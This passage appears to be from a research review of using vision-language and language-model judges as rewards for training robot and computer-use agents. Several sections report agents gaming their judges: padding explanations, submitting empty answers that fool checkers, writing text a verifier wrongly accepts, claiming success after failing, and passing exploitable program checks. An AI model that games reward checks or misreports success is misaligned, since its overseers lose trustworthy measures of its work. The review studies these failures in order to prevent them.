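This score puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false positives, so an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, just below the perfect score of 1.01. A useful judge that accepts every success and 2% of failures scores lower, at 0.99. To reduce the risk of settling on an instruction that rejects everything, the researchers repeat the search from several starting points, with 100 rounds of proposals each time, and take the best result.

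For a task in which the arm moves a can, the search reduced the judge's false-positive rate from 26.1% to zero. The share of successes the judge accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%, so t − f went from 0.74 to 0.69. The new instruction made the reward slightly worse by that measure, but agents trained with it did better. This suggests that agents trained with the old instruction had been learning from the early acceptances. Another possible reason is that successes were rare at first, which makes even random false positives harmful.

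The error rates come from the same demonstrations that the method used to choose the instruction, so they are probably optimistic. All the failures in that set are incomplete versions of successful attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the judge would accept an attempt with the wrong object.

Some of the new instructions added visible details, such as the nut being a grey ring. Others matched the judge's mistakes. One called a blue stick red, apparently because it looked red to the VLM. Such wording may stop working if the camera or lighting changes.

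The researchers then trained agents on four simulated tasks, with ten runs for each source of reward. Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% and outperformed every other VLM reward they tried. RoboReward, a learned reward model that ranked first on its own benchmark, did not lead to meaningful success on any task. In three runs on one real-robot task, putting a lid on a pot, agents trained with Demo2Reward matched those trained with a hand-written success test after about 100 episodes.

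### Random errors and generous errors in the same experiment

Robot experiments rarely separate random errors from errors that depend on behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) separates them using a text task whose true reward can be calculated exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model must then explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in every case.

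They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on several flawed versions of this reward, for 150 steps each, and tracked the true reward throughout. With the exact reward, the model's score on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One flawed version rewarded explanations for including enough features to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it named eight features when three would have been enough. The flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667.

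Random mistakes in reading which features the model had named slowed learning but didn't cause this kind of padding. Errors that left the ranking of explanations mostly intact did no harm. A language model that read the explanations in place of the exact program made errors of this second kind, so an agent doesn't always exploit an imperfect judge.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed reward preferred the worse of two explanations. The reward that led to padding preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. A version that misread each feature with 30% probability did so 30.8% of the time but did not lead to padding. At the same rate of wrong preferences, generous rewards did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones in the original runs. Generous rewards also did more damage in later runs with other models and settings, but how much more was uncertain.

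### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* weights false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives. Earlier evidence that false positives are the greater danger comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids skulls and collects keys. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) gave agents extra rewards for following instructions from players' forums. All the agents in the table also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar parts of the game.

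| Reward for following instructions | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Full matches only, in the right order | 100% |
| Smaller rewards for partial matches, in the right order | 73.3% |
| Partial matches in any order | 16.7% |
| A classifier trained on labelled clips | 16.7% |

The three middle rows use a simulated reward with access to the game's internal state, so poor vision can't explain why the agents with partial-match rewards did worse. In the order-free version, the agent kept trying to earn the reward for the last instruction, which was to walk left to the door. It had not collected the key, so the door stayed shut. A full solution would have earned more in total, but the agent rarely got far enough to find one.

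A year later, Sukai Huang and a different group of colleagues argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They pointed out that an agent with no instruction reward is in the same position as one whose judge misses every success. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with no instruction reward always reached the goal, while agents whose judges gave false positives often did not. These figures are the same as in the earlier paper, so they aren't new evidence. The argument also depends on the agent having the game's own reward and the exploration bonus, because an agent rewarded only by a judge's verdict learns nothing if the judge rejects everything.

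Another simulated test either removed some of the rewards for real progress (false negatives) or added small rewards in the same percentage of irrelevant places (false positives). The false positives lowered the final score more, even though each was a tenth the size of a real reward. But a game has far more irrelevant places than real milestones, so the same percentage probably meant many more false positives than false negatives. The paper also proves that false negatives leave an upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best result, whereas false positives can raise that limit indefinitely. This proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical false positive does more harm than a typical false negative.

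The reward models in this paper measured the similarity between pictures and text, as CLIP does, rather than answering questions like prompted judges. One of them had a precision of 98% on test recordings from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, yet adding its rewards lowered the agent's score from 16.8 to 9.4. The precision figure applies to similarity scores above a threshold, while the agent received the raw scores. But even with the same threshold in training, the agent scored only 10.7.

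Huang and colleagues' remedy is BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. It pays only once, when the similarity s between the behaviour and an instruction reaches a threshold q. They set q so that about 90% of correct recordings would pass. BiMI also pays less for instructions that the reward model often accepts:

reward = max(1[s ≥ q] − P(instruction), 0).

The bracket is 1 if s reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. P is that instruction's share of recent acceptances. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of them, another acceptance earns a reward of 0.6.

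In Minigrid, a set of simple grid-world tasks, BiMI raised the score from 12.4 to 37.5. An agent that received only an exploration bonus scored 55.5, and one that received both rewards scored 57.7, so BiMI mainly stopped the reward model from hurting performance there. Adding BiMI to the exploration bonus helped much more in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0. Players must drink repeatedly to survive in Crafter, and BiMI gives less reward for frequent events.

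Arunkumar and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The difference may come from how often the model succeeds, since false negatives are the more harmful random error on easy tasks. A strict judge is safer for an agent just starting to learn a hard task. Kim and colleagues' judge missed more than a third of the successes, but agents trained on its scores still did much better than those trained on similarity.

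### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows t and f, the formula for random errors can run backwards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replace the judge's verdict R, which is 0 or 1, with

R′ = (R − f)/(t − f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an acceptance becomes 1.125 and a rejection becomes −0.125. A method that succeeds 30% of the time then earns 0.30 on average, which is its true success rate.

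They tested this on desktop agents, with a small VLM that judged each attempt from the instruction and the last screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to estimate the judge's error rates. The agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which resembles GRPO but compares each reward with a network's prediction instead of a group average. The table shows success rates on three separate benchmarks.

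| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected verdicts | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| An agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| An agent per system, corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on raw verdicts improved the agents on every benchmark, which supports the view that training can tolerate a fairly weak judge. Corrected verdicts gave better results in every comparison, but on OSWorld the gain over raw verdicts was only 1.4 percentage points, or about five tasks.

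It is unclear why the correction should help much. It multiplies every reward by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount, so accepted attempts still earn a fixed amount more than rejected ones. In GRPO it would have no effect, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would undo it. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, on average, such a change makes no difference to policy-gradient methods. The gains may come from the larger rewards suiting PPO's other settings, or partly from chance. When one agent trains on all three systems, the correction can at least change how much each system's tasks count, but the gains there were smaller, at 1.4 to 2.0 points.

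The correction also doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. In the phone-case example, it changes the careful method's reward from 0.34 to 0.30 and leaves the shortcut's at 0.50. Correcting the shortcut's reward would require the judge's false-positive rate on the shortcut, which a developer can measure only after noticing the shortcut. Sumyk and Kosovan list a related limitation, that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves.

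### Predicting which errors an agent will find

An agent can learn a shortcut only if it sometimes tries it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the untrained policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the result the pattern's exposure:

exposure = attempts per training step × share that show the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern.

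For example, if a web agent makes 256 attempts per step and ends 10% of them with an unsupported claim of success, and the judge accepts 40% of those, the exposure is about 10 wrongly rewarded attempts per step. A trick that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 1% of attempts has an exposure of about 2. The unsupported claim is less convincing but would be rewarded more often, so the agent should learn it first.

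Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, without images or actions in an environment, using a small language model as the policy and other language models as judges. They studied 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as statements that the answer is correct with no solution. The policy produced these by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, and three runs from an unaltered policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They therefore added the patterns to the policy's earlier training data in different amounts, to vary their frequency separately from the judge's errors.

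The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In six later runs with two patterns each, the policy always exploited the one with higher exposure first. Exposure predicted only the first pattern, and another sometimes replaced it later. In the two runs where the researchers used a rule to block the pattern the policy had exploited before, a different one took its place, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

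All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers, compared with nearly two-thirds on easy problems. Under the GRPO formula, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.0 in a group where the judge accepts 20% of answers, and 0.75 where it accepts 64%. To spread, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers. One pattern did not spread because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% for ordinary answers.

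The method is harder to apply to visual agents because somebody has to list the patterns in advance, and a web agent can fail in far more ways than a short mathematical answer can. But the most likely patterns are already visible in recordings, where web agents often claim success after failing. A developer could count how often an untrained agent makes such claims and how often the judge accepts them.

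### Do reward models and programs fare better?

Agents can exploit a learned reward model in the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a small language model to check answers to math problems, and it did well on a fixed test. After about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker's rewards began to diverge from those of GPT-4o, the reference. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. The other checkers tested stayed close to the reference.

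Lyu and colleagues trained policies against the same checker and against the original model it was trained from. The trained checker was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. The trained checker accepted more of the empty answers, which a test on ordinary answers does not measure.

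More accurate judges can still reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong language-model judge on medical and scientific questions. The strong judge agreed with a panel of other models 92% of the time, and the weak one 76–82%. When the strong judge credited the policy trained with it for meeting new criteria, the panel rejected 15–28% of that credit. This share did not rise during training, so the policy kept benefiting from the judge's errors but did not rely on them increasingly. The results for the phone agents that Bai and colleagues trained are also reassuring, since people and the judge largely agreed on the agents' success rates.

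Agents can exploit program checks too. In the formula, a failure that always passes the check earns 1, and no honest method can earn more. An audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found exploitable checks in many tasks across five benchmarks for command-line agents, even when the attacker could not read the check's code. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a subtler case in reasoning tasks, where models produce answers that pass the check without solving the intended problem.

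Programs are easier to repair because developers can search for errors before training and confirm that a fix works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches for errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. In the hardening project, one model attacks each check, another repairs it, and the next attack targets the repaired version. The project also copies only the agent's expected output into a clean environment before running the check, so the agent can't alter the files the check depends on.

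A program can also be correct but give the model very little to learn from. One of the rewards that Arunkumar and colleagues tested checked whether the model stated the right decision and ignored its reasons. The model already got the decision right almost every time, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. The reward stayed near its maximum while the explanations got no better.

A judge that combines a program with a language model can still be exploited through the language model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. Its verifier compares the agent's changes with a reference solution, using code to check exact details such as identifiers and a language model to judge flexible ones such as the wording of a message. On 450 labelled attempts, the verifier had a precision of 99%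 and a recall of 95%, compared with 53% and 83% for a language model alone.

The team discovered a weakness in an earlier version of this verifier only when they used it for reinforcement learning. The agent learned to write text that the language model wrongly accepted, and its reward rose without a matching improvement on the tasks. The team added a check on the style of the agent's text, which stopped this behaviour.

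## Which reward has trained the better agent

To compare two rewards fairly, a researcher would train the same agent on each, with the same algorithm, tasks and number of attempts, and then measure success using a method that supplied neither reward. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. A new reward usually comes with a new learning algorithm, extra demonstrations or a stronger model, and the experiment compares the whole package with an older one. The results show which package works better, but not how much of the difference came from the reward.

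### The same preferences, with and without a reward model

Luu and colleagues' method, PLARE, trains an agent directly on a VLM's preferences. They compared it with RL-VLM-F, which first fits a reward model to such preferences, and gave both methods the same 10,000 answers from Gemini for each task. For each answer, Gemini received the first, middle and last frames of two segments, so it never rated a whole trajectory. The agents learned from 2,500 recorded attempts per task, about half of them successful. The simulator gave the agents the positions of the arm and the objects, so only Gemini worked from images.

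| Training signal | Open drawer | Sweep into hole | Slide plate | Open door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitating the recordings) | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| RoboCLIP's similarity | 69.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP's similarity | 63.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini's preferences, through a reward model | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
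| Gemini's preferences, directly (PLARE) | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Correct preferences, directly | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |

PLARE's average was 8.3 points higher than that of the agents with a reward model. Both used the same labels, so Gemini's judgement can't explain the gap, but the learning algorithm might. The agents with a reward model used implicit Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning for recorded data, while PLARE used the contrastive objective. Luu and colleagues suggest that RL-VLM-F, which was designed for agents that keep making new attempts, needed more tuning to work with fixed recordings. The researchers did tune PLARE somewhat, by leaving out ties and choosing the best dropout rate for each task. With ties included and one dropout rate for all four tasks, its average was 65.7%, which leaves about half of the advantage.

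The last two rows use the same objective and differ mainly in whether the preferences are correct. Gemini's labels were right 81% of the time on sliding the plate, and its mistakes there did not hurt the agent's performance. On the other three tasks, its labels were right about 70% of the time. The mistakes lowered performance by 14 points on the door task and 19 on the sweeping task, but by only 2 on the drawer task, so the share of wrong labels doesn't by itself determine the damage.

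Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to lift a banana from a plate and to open a drawer, using 100 recordings and 1,000 comparisons. Using CLIP's similarity as the reward failed completely. Training on Gemini's preferences worked both with and without a reward model, and PLARE had the highest success rates. Each method had only ten trials, so one success changes the rate by 10 percentage points, and a larger test could easily change the ranking of the two best methods.

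### Frozen judges against trained reward models

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* comes closer to changing only the reward. It trains a robot policy inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each action. A reward source rates the generated attempts, and GRPO uses the ratings to update the policy. The researchers tried three sources: a frozen Qwen3-VL, the learned reward model Robometer, and a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations from each group of tasks. They measured the policy's success on four groups of ten tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator.

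| Source of reward | World model without data from the test tasks | World model with ten demonstrations per group |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Small classifier | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, with a second check | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Agents trained with rewards from the frozen judge, Qwen3-VL, and from Robometer did about equally well on average. Robometer usually did better on the three groups of shorter tasks, while Qwen3-VL did about 9 points better on the long tasks. Robometer's training data included these tasks, so the test may overstate how good it is. The small classifier made the agent worse than no training at all, because it had learned what clean demonstrations looked like and scored the agent's clumsier attempts incorrectly. A learned reward model therefore needs much more than ten demonstrations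 to compete with a general VLM.

The second check guards against errors in the world model. When the judge accepts an attempt, the system replays the same actions with different random noise and discards the attempt if the judge rejects the new video. The researchers didn't try this with Robometer, so the last row shows how much the check helps, not that one judge is better than another. They also used the full method on a real robot arm, where average success on four tasks rose from 50.0% to 71.7%, but they didn't test any other reward in that experiment.

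*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* reports a much clearer win for a frozen judge. The paper argues that learned reward models are good at improving a policy that already works but poor at training one from scratch. Its method, VLMeg, asks GPT-5.5 for at most one verdict per episode, and only if the episode looks promising.

To decide which episodes are promising, VLMeg generates a video of success. Before training, the researchers adapt a video generator to the task with three to five expert videos. At the start of each episode, the generator takes the first camera image and produces a video of the task being completed from there. A small network turns images into vectors, and the system compares every new camera image with the final part of the generated video:

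sₜ = maxᵢ cos(E(oₜ), E(vᵢ)),

where E(oₜ) is the vector for the current image and E(vᵢ) the vector for frame i of the video. If sₜ never reaches 0.95, VLMeg skips the judge and counts the episode as a failure. Otherwise it picks the image with the highest sₜ and sends it to GPT-5.5, together with the first camera image and the last generated frame. GPT-5.5 answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not.

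The choice of image matters because the arm's position can cause the judge to make mistakes. The researchers tested this with pictures of a robot turning a faucet. When the arm was close to its position in the expert's final frame, the judge was right about all 20 pictures. When the arm was somewhere else, the judge accepted 2 of 10 successes and 2 of 10 failures, so its verdicts did not distinguish success from failure. Without the reference images, the judge's accuracy on the first set of pictures fell from 100% to 42%. These are small tests on a single task.

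At each step the agent receives

rₜ = eₜ + 10R,

where R is the verdict on the episode and eₜ is an exploration reward. The agent earns eₜ by making the scene look more like successive frames of the generated video.

On 12 simulated tasks from MetaWorld, a set of tabletop problems for a robot arm, VLMeg outperformed all five learned reward models in the comparison, including RoboReward and Robometer. All the agents started from scratch, and most trained for 300,000 steps. VLMeg's lead was largest on tasks that needed precision. Agents trained with several of the other models did fairly well at closing doors and drawers.

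The researchers then removed parts of the method and found that the judge helped, but could not train a good agent without the exploration reward. With the exploration reward alone, the agent could get a high reward by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object. With the judge and the gating alone, the verdicts were reliable, but successes were too rare for efficient learning. Showing GPT-5.5 the last image of every episode, instead of the selected one, required more calls, made its verdicts less accurate and produced worse agents. So did replacing GPT-5.5 with an open 8-billion-parameter model.

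The researchers did not pair any of the rival reward models with that exploration reward. For four of the five, they computed one number at the end of the episode and gave it to every step, although three of those four models measure progress between pairs of frames. Robometer gave a reward every two steps, but its agent used a different learning algorithm. Only one rival learned from the expert videos. GPT-5.5 also had a hand-written prompt for each task. The prompt for pressing a button, for example, warned that the post under the button can get shorter before the button is fully down. A fairer test would give RoboReward or Robometer the same exploration reward. Without that test, the results support VLMeg as a whole but provide little evidence about whether a frozen judge beats a learned reward model.

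VLMeg also did better than RoboReward on three tasks with a real arm: closing a drawer, putting an apple on a plate and stacking cubes. A person could guide the arm during training, and with VLMeg, success rose while the person stepped in less often. With RoboReward, which often gave near misses the same credit as successes, interventions stayed frequent and success didn't improve reliably. The extra human help should have favoured RoboReward, so it can't explain VLMeg's lead, but the exploration reward might. RoboReward's rewards did produce large gains in its own real-robot test, where the policy already succeeded occasionally.

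Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, tested a frozen judge in that easier setting, on robots that already had a pretrained policy. In the first stage, the judge describes the video without being given the instruction, so it can't report what the robot was supposed to do as if it had happened. It gets a list of the objects in the scene, because without one the description often left out the object that mattered. In the second stage, it reads the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores a few frames from 0 to 1. Both stages use Gemini 3 Flash.

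One robot had to put the fruit in a bowl but kept picking up an ice cream cone, and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training on the judge's scores, it succeeded every time. When it was trained with TOPReward, which uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the word "True", it ended at 5%. A two-armed robot learned two book-moving tasks from demonstrations recorded on that robot. Memmel and colleagues report that the judge's scores led to gains of 15 and 45 points over the other rewards, including Robometer. But on the second task, a policy that imitated all the recordings without any reward also did well. There, the judge mainly improved speed, cutting the average time of successful attempts from 28.5 seconds to 18.8.

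These results count against the idea that robot training needs a specially trained reward model. But they come from only three tasks, and they compare Gemini 3 Flash with a 4-billion-parameter Robometer. A developer may well face that choice, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reward training from the strength of the underlying model.

In some work on VLM rewards, the VLM plays only a small part. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to find and fetch objects, using the simulator's success signal, a VLM's progress estimates, and a bonus for being confident in their actions. These agents succeeded up to 5 percentage points more often than agents trained on the success signal alone, and up to 10 points more often on unfamiliar tasks. The VLM's estimates only gave the network that predicts future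 reward a better starting point, during the first 200,000 of 50 million steps. Yong and colleagues attribute most of the gain in success to the confidence bonus, and report that the VLM mainly helped the agents finish faster.

### A judge in place of program checks

*SeekJudge* trained desktop agents on either a VLM judge's scores or the program checks that came with the tasks, and describes its judge as the first to match or surpass such checks in online training. The judge is a single model with 9 billion parameters that plays four roles. In the phone-case example, they would work like this:

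1. Condense reads the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed, such as "the products are now sorted by price".
2. Ground works out what each click landed on, such as the "Sort by" menu.
3. Seek reads the resulting text and decides whether it is enough for a verdict. If not, it picks a screenshot and asks a question about it, such as whether the case in the photograph is transparent.
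4. Analyze answers that question from that one screenshot.

Seek and Analyze can run for up to eight rounds. Condense and Ground run while the agent is still working, which helped cut the training delay from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

The researchers separated the roles because a judge reads one screenshot less reliably when many others surround it. They tested a different judge on 123 attempts in which a single screenshot settled the outcome, and always gave it that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same attempt lowered the judge's precision from 56% to 45%. Adding noise images of the same total input length did not cause a similar drop. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* proposes long inputs as a possible reason its judge worked better with five frames. The screenshot experiment suggests that competing content is more harmful than length.

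Seek finally gives the trajectory seven scores, such as how much of the task is complete and how strong the evidence of success is. A small statistical model turns these into a single score S. Seek also assigns each step to one of nine classes, worth between −0.15 and +0.15. For an attempt with N steps, the reward is

R = S + (2/N) Σ sₖ,

where sₖ is the value of step k. Suppose a ten-step attempt at the phone-case task has S = 0.80. Choosing the opaque case from the photographs earns 0.10, putting it in the cart earns 0.15, one detour costs 0.05, and the other steps are neutral. The step values add up to 0.20, so R = 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.84.

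SeekJudge is a distilled judge, not a prompted one. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash first performed the four roles on about 11,000 recorded trajectories, and the smaller model learned to reproduce their outputs. OpenWebRL also trained agents with a distilled judge, and they were about as good as those trained with GPT-4.1.

The researchers compared the rewards on OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, the slide editor Impress and the operating system. They trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with a separate policy for each kind of task and each reward. They also tried two other VLM judges that answer yes or no. CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once, and OS-Themis splits the work among several model roles. The researchers measured every agent's success with OSWorld's program checks.

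| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

On the test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge had an average success rate 3.3 points higher than agents trained on the program checks. Their success rate was 0.9 to 8.4 points higher in five of the six combinations of agent and application, and 2.5 points lower in the sixth. Agents trained with CUAJudge or OS-Themis did slightly worse on average than those trained on the checks, so replacing a program with a VLM judge is not an improvement in itself.

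The 3.3-point gain could be due to chance. Its standard error of 1.15 points would normally make that unlikely, but it is estimated from only three pairs of repeated runs, so a 95% confidence interval extends from about −0.4 to 6.9 points. The standard error also leaves out the variation from which tasks ended up in the test. Each application had only 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks, with 58 test tasks in all.

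The way of measuring success favoured agents trained on the program checks, because an agent that learned a valid solution from SeekJudge loses points if a check rejects it. Agents trained on the checks were 7 to 8 points ahead on the training tasks but behind on the test tasks, possibly because they overfitted to a small number of tasks. The test figures are averages over five checkpoints in a run of 75 training steps, so they depend on how fast an agent learns as well as how good it is at the end. Agents trained with SeekJudge were ahead at all five checkpoints, but those trained on program checks were still improving when the runs ended.

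### What the step scores added

The researchers trained UI-TARS on the Impress tasks with simpler versions of the reward to find out whether the detailed scores mattered.

| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks, yes or no | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score only | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, trajectory and step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |

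The plain yes-or-no reward already gave better test results than the program checks, so the finer scores can't be the whole reason for SeekJudge's advantage. Adding the step scores to the trajectory score raised test success by 5.2 points. Given the measured run-to-run variation, a difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so this gain is promising but uncertain. Giving each step its own reward, instead of adding the average step score to the trajectory score, didn't help consistently. It changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points, depending on the agent and the application.

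SeekJudge's reward also partly depends on the program checks it replaced. The researchers fitted the model that calculates S to about 1,000 attempts, labelled by program checks, that the untrained agents had made on tasks from the same three applications. CUAJudge and OS-Themis received no such adjustment. When the researchers used a version fitted to other benchmarks, UI-TARS reached 36.5% on the Impress test tasks, 6.1 points higher than when it was trained with the program checks. This result is reassuring, but they tested that version in only one of the six combinations.

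### When the judge reports more progress than the program

During training, the researchers rated every attempt with both the judge and the program checks. If an agent learns to exploit the judge, success according to the judge rises faster than success according to the checks. The table shows the rise in percentage points over the whole run for Qwen3-VL, averaged over the three applications.

| Reward | Rise according to the reward | Rise according to program checks | Difference |
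|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The agent improved by 30 points according to CUAJudge's verdicts, but the program checks confirmed only 5. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its agent also learned little, so resistance to exploitation is not enough to make a reward good. OS-Themis was strict, with an acceptance rate 17 points below that of the checks at the start and 14 points below at the end.

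SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points could be exploitation, or they could include valid solutions that the checks rejected. Another experiment in the paper gives good evidence that such rejections happen. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judged about 1,000 attempts from a different benchmark and disagreed with the program checks on 71. A reviewer who didn't know which verdict was Codex's agreed with Codex on 48 of those. This doesn't show that SeekJudge was right when it disagreed with the checks, because Codex ran on GPT-5.5, a far more expensive model. It also misses any attempts on which Codex and the checks made the same mistake.

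To test SeekJudge's verdicts directly, the researchers built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 attempts in 177 applications. People labelled the outcome of each attempt and each of the 5,634 steps. The researchers made the set hard on purpose by keeping attempts on which SeekJudge's teacher models were uncertain. The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
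|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| SeekJudge, 9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.0% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3% | 51.5% | 59.8% |

SeekJudge's score is slightly higher because it uses a statistical model fitted partly to this benchmark. With a version fitted only to *AgentRewardBench*, SeekJudge's F1 was 70.1%. Both versions of CUAJudge had higher precision than SeekJudge here, yet the agent exploited CUAJudge far more in training. Precision on fixed recordings evidently doesn't predict how much an agent will exploit a judge when trained against it.

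SeekJudge was much worse at rating steps. It found only a third of the harmful steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were harmful. With errors this frequent, the erratic results from rewarding each step separately are unsurprising.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better agent?

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the judge, keeping the agent, tasks and GRPO settings fixed. After an attempt, its judge can have a second model operate the computer to look for evidence that the screenshots don't contain, for example by opening a settings page to confirm that an option is off. Training the judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, on OSWorld attempts scored by program checks raised its agreement with the checks from 73.7% to 82.0%.

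They then trained a desktop agent with each of three judges: the judge before this training, the same judge after it, and ZeroGUI, an existing judge that reads only the recorded screenshots. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed at least once in four tries, according to program checks.

| Source of reward | All 280 tasks | 74 new tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 123 | 13 |
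| ZeroGUI | 127 | 15 |
| VeriCUA's judge, before training | 128 | 15 |
| VeriCUA's judge, after training | 132 | 17 |

The more accurate judge produced the best agent, but an 8-point improvement in agreement brought only four more completed tasks, and two more among the new tasks. Differences this small could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues did not train an agent on the program checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge's remaining errors hurt the agent's performance.

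### The comparisons side by side

The next table combines these studies with several from earlier sections. The tasks and starting agents differ between rows, so the success rates are comparable only within a row.

| Study | What the judge rated, and which model | Baseline | Result | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues | Three frames from each of two segments; Gemini | Reward model fitted to the same preferences | 70.0% against 61.7% | Different learning algorithm; more tuning for the new method |
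| *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* | Imagined attempts; frozen Qwen3-VL | Robometer | 49.4% against 50.6%, and 54.5% against 53.2% | Robometer's training data included the test tasks |
| *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* | One selected image per promising episode; GPT-5.5 | Five learned reward models in simulation, RoboReward on a real arm | Better on all 12 simulated and 3 real tasks | Exploration reward and generated videos; human help on the real arm |
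| Memmel and colleagues | Frames from the whole video; Gemini 3 Flash | Robometer and TOPReward | 15 and 45 points better on two tasks | Very few tasks; models of different strength |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | Five frames from the whole video; prompted judge | RoboReward and other VLM rewards | Better on all four simulated tasks | Demonstrations used to tune the prompt |
| Lee and colleagues | Whole attempt; RoboReward 8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 50% against 10%, and 80% against 45% | Two tasks with 20 trials each |
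| Kim and colleagues | Whole attempt with commands; Gemini 1.5 Pro | Simulator's success signal | 57.8% against 75.3% | Best result during training, not the final one |
| *SeekJudge* | Whole trajectory; distilled 9B judge | Program checks | 29.8% against 26.5% | Score fitted partly to program verdicts; 58 test tasks |
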